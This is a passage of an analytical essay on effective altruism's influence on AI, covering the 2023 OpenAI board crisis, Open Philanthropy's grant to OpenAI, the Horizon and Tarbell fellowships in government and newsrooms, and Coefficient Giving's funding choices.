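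Altman's allies spent the weekend trying to reverse the decision. McCauley later testified that directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Toner said that a company lawyer tried to pressure her, which she called intimidation (Robison 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members*). When executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would betray its mission, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever confirmed the exchange under oath in October 2025 and added that Toner had put it even more directly (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

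The remark horrified people who thought of OpenAI as a company. But OpenAI's charter put its duty to humanity ahead of its duty to investors, so a director had to be able to imagine a case in which closing OpenAI was right. Sutskever agreed that such cases could exist but thought this was definitely not one of them.

Directors also spoke to Anthropic that weekend about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that both Amodeis joined a call and that practical obstacles ended the talks almost at once. He said he was very unhappy with the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes Toner's denial that she set up the call or that the other directors favoured a merger. She did testify that making Dario Amodei chief executive was "an option worth considering",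 according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger*, a summary of reporting by The Verge. Even on her version, the directors considered handing OpenAI to the head of a rival whose president was married to Toner's former boss, which was bound to look bad once it came out.

Late on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, which had pledged a total of $13 billion to OpenAI, said it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run their own research team. On Monday some 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever later testified that he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way, and that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

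The letter is good evidence that the board had badly misjudged its staff, but much weaker evidence about whether Altman had misled the directors, which most employees were in no position to know. Many of them also stood to make a great deal of money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was unlikely to go ahead if employees left en masse.

Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Bret Taylor, formerly of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board. D'Angelo stayed on it, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Fortune (2023) quotes Shear, who had been chief executive for about two days, as saying he was "deeply pleased".

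### Safety or candour

The board would not say what Altman had been less than candid about, so other people speculated that effective altruists had fired him to slow OpenAI down. Two directors had links to the movement, which was worried about AI, and OpenAI was selling AI as fast as it could.

The vote count gives this story some support. Four of the six board members voted to remove Altman, a bare majority, so he would have kept his job if either Toner or McCauley had backed him. But the same is true of Sutskever and D'Angelo, and the case against Altman began with Sutskever.

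Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures of 2023 created that majority. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email, and only to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, because he feared that Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them.

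Most of the memo's evidence came from Murati, who was not an effective altruist either. In recorded testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, she said that Altman told different people opposite things and had sometimes deceived her, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports.

Toner's account has changed little since she first gave it at length. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported her saying that the board learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter, and she repeated this at the trial. She also testified that the dismissal had no single cause, and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.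 McCauley similarly testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported.

One disputed incident concerned a paper Toner co-wrote in October 2023, which compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported removing her. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman then misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner gone. If that is right, he misrepresented one director's views to another in order to change who sat on the board, which directors of almost any company would treat as serious.

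Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Altman's side exposed weaknesses in the case against him. Sutskever admitted under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer that he had not checked Murati's claims with several of the people they concerned, because it "didn't occur" to him. He had also passed on a third-hand story that Altman's previous employer had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the board's handling of the affair was "amateur city".

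The witnesses had their own interests. Toner and McCauley were defending their heavily criticised decision to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever and Murati have both founded rival companies. But Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his lawyers, which gave him some reason to be less critical of Altman.

An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale also found that the dispute was about trust. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the published summary, quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), worries about safety, security, the speed of development, finances or statements to investors had not prompted the dismissal. The board had acted within its "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor said the old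 board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). I would not rely too heavily on the review, because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI never released the full report. But Shear had said publicly on his first day, when he worked for the directors who had dismissed Altman, that they had told him the dismissal was not over any specific disagreement about safety.

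OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late and that the judge accepted its advisory verdict, so neither had to decide who was right or whether Altman lied.

Safety and candour were harder to separate than the review's summary suggests. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of dishonesty about a safety check, alleging that he had misreported to Murati what a company lawyer had said about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever later conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone before the board. *The New Yorker*'s 2026 investigation, summarised in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), found that some directors thought Altman's honesty mattered more than another chief executive's would, because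 his job gave him unusual power over humanity's future.

I think the directors lost trust in Altman for reasons that had little to do with effective altruism, and that their beliefs about AI made them less willing to tolerate dishonesty. Those beliefs probably mattered more after the dismissal, when Toner was willing to contemplate the company's collapse and most people in her position would have given in sooner. But Sutskever gave in even though he feared advanced AI as much as anyone on the board.

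### The backlash

The more careful explanation of Altman's dismissal came months or years later, after critics had already blamed effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in November 2023 that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back AI's benefits to the world. *The Wall Street Journal* ran an article on how a "fervent belief" had fuelled the crisis. Many people in technology saw it as the second corporate disaster in a year with effective altruists at its centre, and cared little that FTX had collapsed through fraud while OpenAI had survived a boardroom fight.

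The crisis also gave a much larger audience to effective accelerationism, a technology subculture that wants AI developed as fast as possible. It began on Twitter in 2022, and its name, usually shortened to "e/acc", is a play on effective altruism. Its best-known founder posted as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer. The founders drew on thermodynamics to argue that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use up energy. They saw life, markets and machine intelligence as continuing that process, and concluded that people should help it along. Even if the physics were right, that conclusion would not follow, because a tendency in nature may be bad for us. The founders also professed no special loyalty to biological life.

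The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one of the movement's wealthier sympathisers, had a better argument. In a manifesto published a month before the crisis, he listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology and argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Effective altruists ought to take this argument seriously because they reason in the same way. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would result in 60 million deaths among eight billion people, or 0.75%. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. So although both sides talk a lot about values, they mostly disagree about two questions of fact: how likely catastrophe is and whether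 delay would make it less likely.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given heavily to AI safety and invested in Anthropic, drew a different lesson from the crisis. He told Semafor that it highlighted "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not rely on them to work as intended. I think he was right. The directors had complete formal authority over OpenAI, but the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them, which would have left the board governing a company without employees. A director with better evidence and more tact might have lasted longer, but the staff and Microsoft would have had the same power. For anyone who accepts this, the natural next step is to ask governments for rules that a company's staff and investors cannot overturn within days.

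The people most worried about safety also lost influence inside OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded two teams working on long-term AI risks, including hers, and she left.

### Whether the grant helped to start the race

Critics in and around effective altruism have nearly the opposite complaint from Khosla's. They say Open Philanthropy gave money and credibility to OpenAI, which then set off the commercial AI race that effective altruists now want to slow.

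Hoffman (2017) made an early version of this argument in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, within weeks of the grant. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI-safety grants combined. OpenAI's backers had pledged up to $1 billion, so Hoffman doubted that OpenAI needed the money and concluded that the grant's real benefit to OpenAI was endorsement as an AI-safety project.

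Defenders reply that OpenAI already existed and would have carried on without the grant. They think it would most likely have run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit arm before 2019. They add that Altman had not pressed for the money and had treated the board seat as an invitation. This reply answers the claim that Open Philanthropy created OpenAI, but few careful critics make that claim. The careful critics are comparing the actual OpenAI with a slightly poorer and slower one.

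OpenAI received less than its donors had pledged. Its donations as a nonprofit came to somewhat more than $130 million. OPB puts Musk's donations at $38 million, so Open Philanthropy, with $30 million, gave nearly as much as the man usually described as OpenAI's main early funder. Suppose, for illustration, that each $1 million bought one experiment with a 1% chance of the breakthrough that would attract big investors. Without the grant, OpenAI would have had about $100 million, and the chance of at least one breakthrough would have been 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With the grant, it would have been about 73%. Ten percentage points would be a large effect for one grant, though the true figure is probably smaller, because OpenAI could have raised some of the money elsewhere. After Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, another $30 million would have made little difference.

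The effect of the endorsement is harder to measure. Effective altruists who wanted to work on AI safety had more reason to join a laboratory that their largest funder had backed, and many did. Some of them did valuable safety research there, and some of the same people also helped improve the models.

Most of what Open Philanthropy got in return is private. Karnofsky has said that the seat let it help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, and people who know more say that confidentiality prevents them from giving examples. In 2017, Open Philanthropy's test was whether the partnership would make a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Outsiders still can't tell whether it did. The public part of the story is not encouraging, since directors who shared the funder's worries used their full legal powers and lost within five days.

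## Funding for policy staff, researchers and journalists in Washington

Open Philanthropy was paying for AI expertise in Washington years before the OpenAI crisis. It was the main funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University think tank where Helen Toner worked. In 2022 it helped start a fellowship that pays AI specialists to work in government, and it later became the largest donor to a similar programme for journalists. Critics call this a covert influence campaign. The people who run the programmes say they supply knowledge that government offices and newsrooms badly need.

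### How the fellowships work

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that places specialists in AI and biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, used to recruit staff for CSET, where he found it risky to hire technical people who had never worked in policy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview with Zwetsloot, explains the process:

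1. A donor gives money to Horizon. Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for the first class of fellows, in 2022.
2. Horizon chooses the fellows and gives them about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policymaking works and how to write for officials.
3. Fellows and possible hosts interview each other, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides want it.
4. The fellow works full time for the host for one or two years while Horizon pays the salary. The host and the fellow decide what the work is.
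5. Horizon helps the fellow to find a permanent job, preferably in public service.

In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year plus a stipend for health insurance, and recent graduates earned $70,000. A later advertisement on a Rutgers University jobs site listed salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. The host gets a specialist without paying a salary, which is valuable to a congressional office with a small staff budget.

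Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment written for donors, counts more than 50 placements and reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge treats this retention as a success, but a critic can read it as proof that the funder's influence continues after its funding ends.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It reports that Horizon received $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. The article presents the two as separate supporters, but both sums come from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. If Horizon spent the $11.8 million only on fellows' salaries,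 it could pay about 110 fellows the standard salary for a year.

Later money is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from tax filings, shows that Horizon's two largest gifts in 2024 came from National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). Both run donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor put money into a charity, take the tax deduction and recommend grants later. The filings name the charity that holds the account but not the donor, and they list the purpose of the $7.5 million gift as "health". An outsider can't tell from this whether Horizon still depends on Moskovitz and Tuna or has found other rich supporters.

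Horizon says it takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. The rule probably stops crude attempts to buy legislation, but a donor who thinks Washington should pay more attention to AI can further that goal just by funding AI specialists, whatever those specialists believe.

### What Politico reported

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for *Fortune* in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The three senators leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked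 at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees that were helping to write AI rules.

Politico documented who paid these people and where they worked. It also made the larger claim that they belonged to a network pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks, which critics feared would distract Congress from rules that would bind technology companies sooner. That claim depends on what the fellows worked on, and there was much less evidence about that. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on Russian biotechnology, and that one had helped to run the government's free Covid test programme. He chose these examples himself, but they show that the fellows' work was not limited to the risk of human extinction.

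Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, but "covertly" is too strong, because Open Philanthropy had listed fellows on its website with their biographies and placements. One of those listed worked on technology and energy for Senator Martin Heinrich, one of Schumer's three partners. The arrangement was also legal. Lazzaro cites the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. Still, someone meeting a Senate aide to discuss a bill is unlikely to look for that aide on a foundation's website first, and the offices could have told people directly who was paying the fellows.

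The influence of researchers is better documented than that of fellows. In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. According to the Washington Examiner, he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". He had an incentive to exaggerate to his own staff, but his statement is unusually direct evidence that a grantee affected policy. It doesn't show that Open Philanthropy told RAND what to recommend, and RAND had been advising the government for about seventy years before it took this money.

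Politico returned to the subject in February 2024, reporting that two nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, had begun to lobby Congress openly. Their registered lobbyists were asking for particular laws. Nirit Weiss-Blatt cites the story in Techdirt and says effective altruists want a strict licensing regime, limits on open-source models (which anyone can download and modify) and criminal liability for developers. Some safety advocates do want these things, but the lobbying of two organisations is poor evidence of what a whole movement wants. It also shows nothing about Horizon's fellows, some of whom have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

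### The half-billion-dollar estimate

In December 2023 Weiss-Blatt also estimated in her newsletter, *AI Panic*, that effective altruist sources had put about half a billion dollars into organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She reached the figure by adding up grants, most of which the funders had published themselves. The total covers several years and many kinds of recipient, including university laboratories, training courses and policy institutes. Trump administration officials later derided this wider network as the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

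The estimate is plausible. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016, and half a billion dollars over the eight years to 2023 comes to about $60 million a year, which its largest donors could easily afford. But any such total depends on difficult choices about what to include. The FTX Future Fund collapsed before it had paid all the grants it announced, so a list of announcements overstates what recipients got. Open Philanthropy described its grant to OpenAI as AI-safety funding, but counting it as money spent on spreading alarm would be odd.

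The grants are documented, but the claim that they share a purpose is largely an inference. A mathematician who studies how neural networks represent information and a lobbyist who wants a licensing law may have little in common besides a donor. A large part of the half billion went to technical research, so the total should not be quoted as a lobbying budget.

### Paying for journalists

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places fellows in newsrooms, much as Horizon places them in government. Its *Fellowship* page describes three months of training followed by nine months as a reporter at a host newsroom. Tarbell interviews applicants first, and then the newsrooms do. Tarbell pays fellows $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Past hosts include CBS News, *Time* and *MIT Technology Review*. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

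The *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* entry in Manifund's public database of AI-safety grants lists $25,993,457 in grants to Tarbell since 2022. Coefficient Giving provided 89% of the money, Jaan Tallinn $2.1 million, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, $150,000. In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would distribute at least $10 million to newsrooms and other media ventures by the end of 2027. Roush (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that the grants can pay for whole reporting teams. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that the first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a National Public Radio (NPR) podcast, and that NPR would get a separate $250,000.

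Under Tarbell's rules, neither it nor its donors control what fellows write. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* tested this indirectly by reviewing articles by the 2025 fellows, and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. The fellows had also written about chatbots and eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy that data centres use. These are present-day harms that critics on the left accuse effective altruists of ignoring, so the range of subjects doesn't fit the charge of a narrow agenda very well. The review also didn't compare the fellows with AI reporters who don't receive Tarbell's money. Those reporters write about deepfakes and data centres too, and the article notes that negative headlines attract more readers.

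The *Examiner*'s best example is a story by Tarbell's fellow at NBC News about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its critics. One of those critics, the Future of Life Institute, helps to fund Tarbell, and NBC's article disclosed the connection. Disclosure is harder when the link is less obvious. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, an AI-testing organisation that has also received money from Open Philanthropy. In 2025 he recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell after several Tarbell reporters had interviewed him. He praised them for reading the research and asking critical questions, and said he did not mean that they shared his opinions. That may well be true, but few newspapers would be comfortable with a source helping to fund the reporters who interview him.

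Tarbell probably has more influence through the jobs it creates than through any control over articles. NBC took on a Tarbell fellow in September 2025 and announced major layoffs a month later. When newsrooms are shrinking, a donor who pays for AI reporters changes how much coverage AI gets, even without changing what the articles say. Much the same is true of Horizon. This is the most convincing criticism of both programmes, and it applies even if nobody broke a rule.

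The *Washington Examiner* reported on 17 September 2026 that allies of Anthropic are backing organisations that warn about AI (Crozier, 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). "Allies" could mean anyone from people acting on Anthropic's secret instructions to people who share its worries about AI. Tarbell does have a financial connection to Anthropic through Tallinn and Moskovitz, who both invested early in the company. But Anthropic is not among the 11 funders in Manifund's records, and an investor's donation is weak evidence that the company is directing the work.

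The complaint that Tarbell depends on one funder is stronger, but not everyone in the movement wants to change that. Marcus Abramovitch, another small donor to Tarbell, wrote that he was "not a fan of trying very hard" to raise money from sources other than Open Philanthropy. Relying on Open Philanthropy may save time on fundraising, but it leaves Tarbell's editorial rules to protect its independence, since it would struggle without its main donor.

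Foundations of many kinds pay for journalism. Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* announces grants of up to $25,000 each for nine reporters in 2026, and says technology companies are "capturing media through grantmaking" and promoting stories about extinction. The programme takes nearly the opposite view of AI risk from effective altruist funders but uses a similar method. The practice is common, which is a good defence against the charge that effective altruists invented something sinister, but it may still deserve better disclosure.

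### Whether the rules would help big companies

Many critics suspect that AI-safety policy leads to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. In *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, Hallas (2026) reports a recent version of this charge, that the push for safety rules is designed to sideline American companies that favour open-source models.

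The worry is economically sound because a fixed compliance cost burdens small developers more than large ones. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 0.2% of the budget of a company spending $1 billion on a model, but 20% of the budget of a company spending $10 million. The large company may be happy to pay if the law drives the small one out of business. Many people became suspicious when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate in May 2023 to require licenses for powerful AI systems.

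California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, is the best test so far, because the companies had to take a position on a bill that an organisation close to the movement, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, sponsored with others and helped to write. The bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a start-up spending $10 million would have been exempt. Developers of covered models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. In the example above, the burden on any covered developer would have been at most 2% of its training budget.

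OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The legislature passed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Opposition from the largest AI companies suggests that the safety network, which sponsored the bill, was not working for them.

Anthropic is a harder case because it asked for changes to SB 1047 and legislators made several of them, including dropping a proposed new regulator and narrowing the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A sceptic could say that one well-connected company got a law it could accept while its rivals did not. The bill's history also leaves part of the open-source charge unanswered. Critics argued that a company releasing a model for anyone to modify could be held responsible for what strangers did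 with it, whatever the company's budget. But OpenAI and Google had the most to gain from such a burden on Meta, because they sell access to their best models instead of releasing them, and they opposed the bill too.

Export controls on advanced chips fit the capture story better. They limit Chinese competition, so American AI developers may benefit even if the motive is safety or national security. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most powerful chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill, and nothing public shows what the fellow contributed. But the bill would cost the chipmaker Nvidia foreign sales, and many national security hawks with no link to effective altruism want the same policy.

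### Comparison with industry lobbying

Defenders of the network often point out that technology companies spend far more on influence. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. In 2024, Meta spent about $24 million and OpenAI spent $1.76 million, up from $260,000 for OpenAI in 2023. These figures cover every subject the companies lobbied on, including taxes and antitrust, so only part of the money went to lobbying on AI.

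Comparing such figures with Weiss-Blatt's half billion, or with Horizon's budget, is misleading because the official lobbying totals cover only paid contact with officials on behalf of a client. They exclude fellowships, research grants and journalism, all of which companies also fund. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). According to Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, Horizon has given the same association $150,000, so both sides have used the same intermediary.

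| Kind of spending | AI-safety funders and groups | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Registered federal lobbying | Two small nonprofits that Politico described in 2024, plus a few others since | Nearly $69 million from five companies in 2022, on all subjects |
| Staff placed in government | Horizon: almost $3 million to start, then $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023 | AI fellows in the Senate, through the AAAS |
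| Journalism | Tarbell: at least $10 million in new grants by the end of 2027 | OpenAI: $10 million in new support for the Lenfest Institute's newsroom AI fellowships |

The journalism figures are the closest match, although Tarbell pays for reporting about AI while Lenfest's fellowships help local newsrooms to use it. Half of OpenAI's contribution is credits for its own products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*), so the cash is $5 million.

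The companies spend far more than the safety funders on registered lobbying, even if only a tenth of the $69 million concerned AI. The safety funders may well spend more on specialist staff inside government, where Horizon has few rivals of its size that focus on AI. These comparisons exclude campaign spending, which grew much larger in 2026. If Horizon's fellows count as an influence operation, so should the fellows that Google and Microsoft help pay for. Lobbyists' mandatory quarterly reports cover neither group of fellows.

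## Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving and dependence on one fortune

Horizon, Tarbell and RAND have all relied on money from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They intend to give away the vast majority of their fortune in their lifetimes and have given more than $4 billion so far with the help of Coefficient Giving. No other donor has given nearly as much to effective altruist causes, and much of the movement therefore depends on the couple's judgement and the value of their assets.

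### How the money moves

The couple give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which Coefficient advises on where to give. Coefficient began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017).

A Coefficient grantmaker investigates a proposal and decides whether to back it. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient then recommends the grant to Good Ventures, which pays for it. Good Ventures can refuse, though for years Moskovitz deferred to the staff even on causes he had doubts about. Coefficient has little money of its own, so a grant that Good Ventures refuses usually doesn't go ahead unless another donor funds it. Moskovitz also sat on Coefficient's board in 2024 but did not have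 a controlling vote.

For much of its global health giving, Coefficient sets aside a sum and GiveWell chooses the programmes that receive it. This lets Coefficient give away a lot of money without hiring many more staff.

Coefficient directed more than $1 billion in 2025, and donors other than Good Ventures gave just over $200 million of it (Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026)). Good Ventures therefore supplied roughly 80%. If Good Ventures had given a quarter less, the other donors would have had to double their giving to fill the gap.

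### Whether AI gets more than global health

Critics and defenders of the movement disagree about which causes receive the most money. Jacobin classifies nearly $490 million (58%) of Coefficient's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants as "long-term and existential risk" and about $150 million (18%) as global health. CEA's Zachary Robinson told the news agency AFP that global health and development has for many years received "much more money than AI" (eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026)).

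Jacobin's figures come from a website that collects the grants funders publish. When its creator introduced it in *EA Grants Database*, a reader noticed that it listed no Coefficient grants after September, although Coefficient's own pages showed some. The creator fixed that, but a larger gap probably remains, since the database total is at least $160 million below the sum Coefficient says it directed. This may be because Open Philanthropy used to publish an overview of its grants, whereas Coefficient now features only selected ones, according to a reply in *Eric Dalva’s quick takes*.

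Even if all $160 million of the missing money went to global health, it would have received about 31% of the total, compared with 49% for long-term risk. Coefficient itself reports committing $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people), plus $65 million to biosecurity, which aims to prevent pandemics and biological attacks. The combined $416 million is somewhat less than Jacobin's figure, perhaps because it leaves out some AI policy grants. By either figure, Coefficient spent about three times as much on these risks as on global health.

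Jacobin's categories still need to be interpreted carefully. About $200 million of its $840 million falls into neither category, because Coefficient also funds farm animal welfare, housing reform and economic growth. A good respirator would also protect people alive today in the next pandemic, however a database classifies the grant that paid for it.

Robinson was talking about the whole movement, and GiveWell has many other donors. Those donors gave it $307 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). Coefficient was also giving GiveWell's programmes about $100 million a year under an earlier three-year commitment. The two amounts together are about 2.4 times what Coefficient committed to AI safety that year, so "much more" was fair.

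| Year | Coefficient's AI safety grants | GiveWell's global health money |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $307 million, excluding Coefficient's share |
| 2025 | $351 million | $418 million in grants, from all donors |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Likely to approach or exceed $1 billion, from all donors |

GiveWell's 2025 and 2026 figures come from its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Neither column is complete, because other people fund AI safety and Coefficient also makes health grants without GiveWell. But in 2025 GiveWell's grants were only about 19% larger than Coefficient's AI grants, and in 2026 the two may be about equal. Robinson's claim holds for most of the movement's history, but it was out of date by the time AFP published it in November 2026.

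Jacobin's figures were also becoming outdated. In July 2026, Coefficient raised its 2026 allocation for GiveWell's programmes from $175 million to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Repeating Jacobin's count for 2026 would probably show global health much closer to AI, though Coefficient calls the increase a "one-off surge" and does not expect to repeat it every year.

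### The withdrawals of 2024

In 2024, Good Ventures showed how quickly one donor's change of mind could affect the movement. It announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one area. It said that working in so many fields had stretched its leaders too thin. It also said that it, not the staff of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had made the decision.

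Good Ventures did not name the causes, so grantees and readers pieced together a list. It included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp and insects. Also on the list were research on whether AI systems, or "digital minds", could have experiences that matter morally, and community-building among rationalists, the people around the LessWrong forum.

Many effective altruists concluded that Moskovitz was protecting his reputation. He seemed to agree at first, then took this back because he thought readers had misunderstood him. In a long public exchange with critics, he argued that "PR risk" was too narrow a description because each cause caused him stress and used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of to spare than money. For example, he had thought about insects for a long time and still wasn't convinced that they should get money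 that could help chickens, cows or pigs.

Some of his other examples were about reputation, or something close to it. People in San Francisco blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney because in 2019 he had funded, for unrelated reasons, a group that later backed the prosecutor. Moskovitz had not voted for him. He had once proposed funding an independent grantmaker so that he could disclaim its choices, but his team persuaded him that critics would hold him responsible anyway. He also did not want to find out that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed.

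So reputation and a lack of conviction were both part of the explanation. If Good Ventures hoped to avoid political attacks, it had little success. Two years after the movement's largest donor stopped funding work on shrimp, a 2026 White House memo accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families", eNCA reports.

Rethink Priorities was among those that lost money. Good Ventures had supported much of the group's work on invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect research through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities had probably also lost significant funding for research on digital minds, though this estimate was speculative.

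In the same discussion, Habryka of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, said that Open Philanthropy had become very reluctant to fund anything that looked right-wing by American standards. Another participant replied only that this was false. A third pointed to grants for immigration work at the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and for criminal-justice work at the American Conservative Union. These grants show that Open Philanthropy had sometimes funded the right, but the American Conservative Union grant dates from 2021 and Habryka was mainly describing what happened later. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures was "now open" to considering more right-of-centre work on AI policy, which suggests that Habryka had been at least partly correct.

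### One donor's limits

Effective altruists are supposed to choose causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, but Good Ventures also required its leaders to have enough conviction and energy to stand behind a cause. It conceded that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good, and said its decision was not a judgement on the value of the grantees' work.

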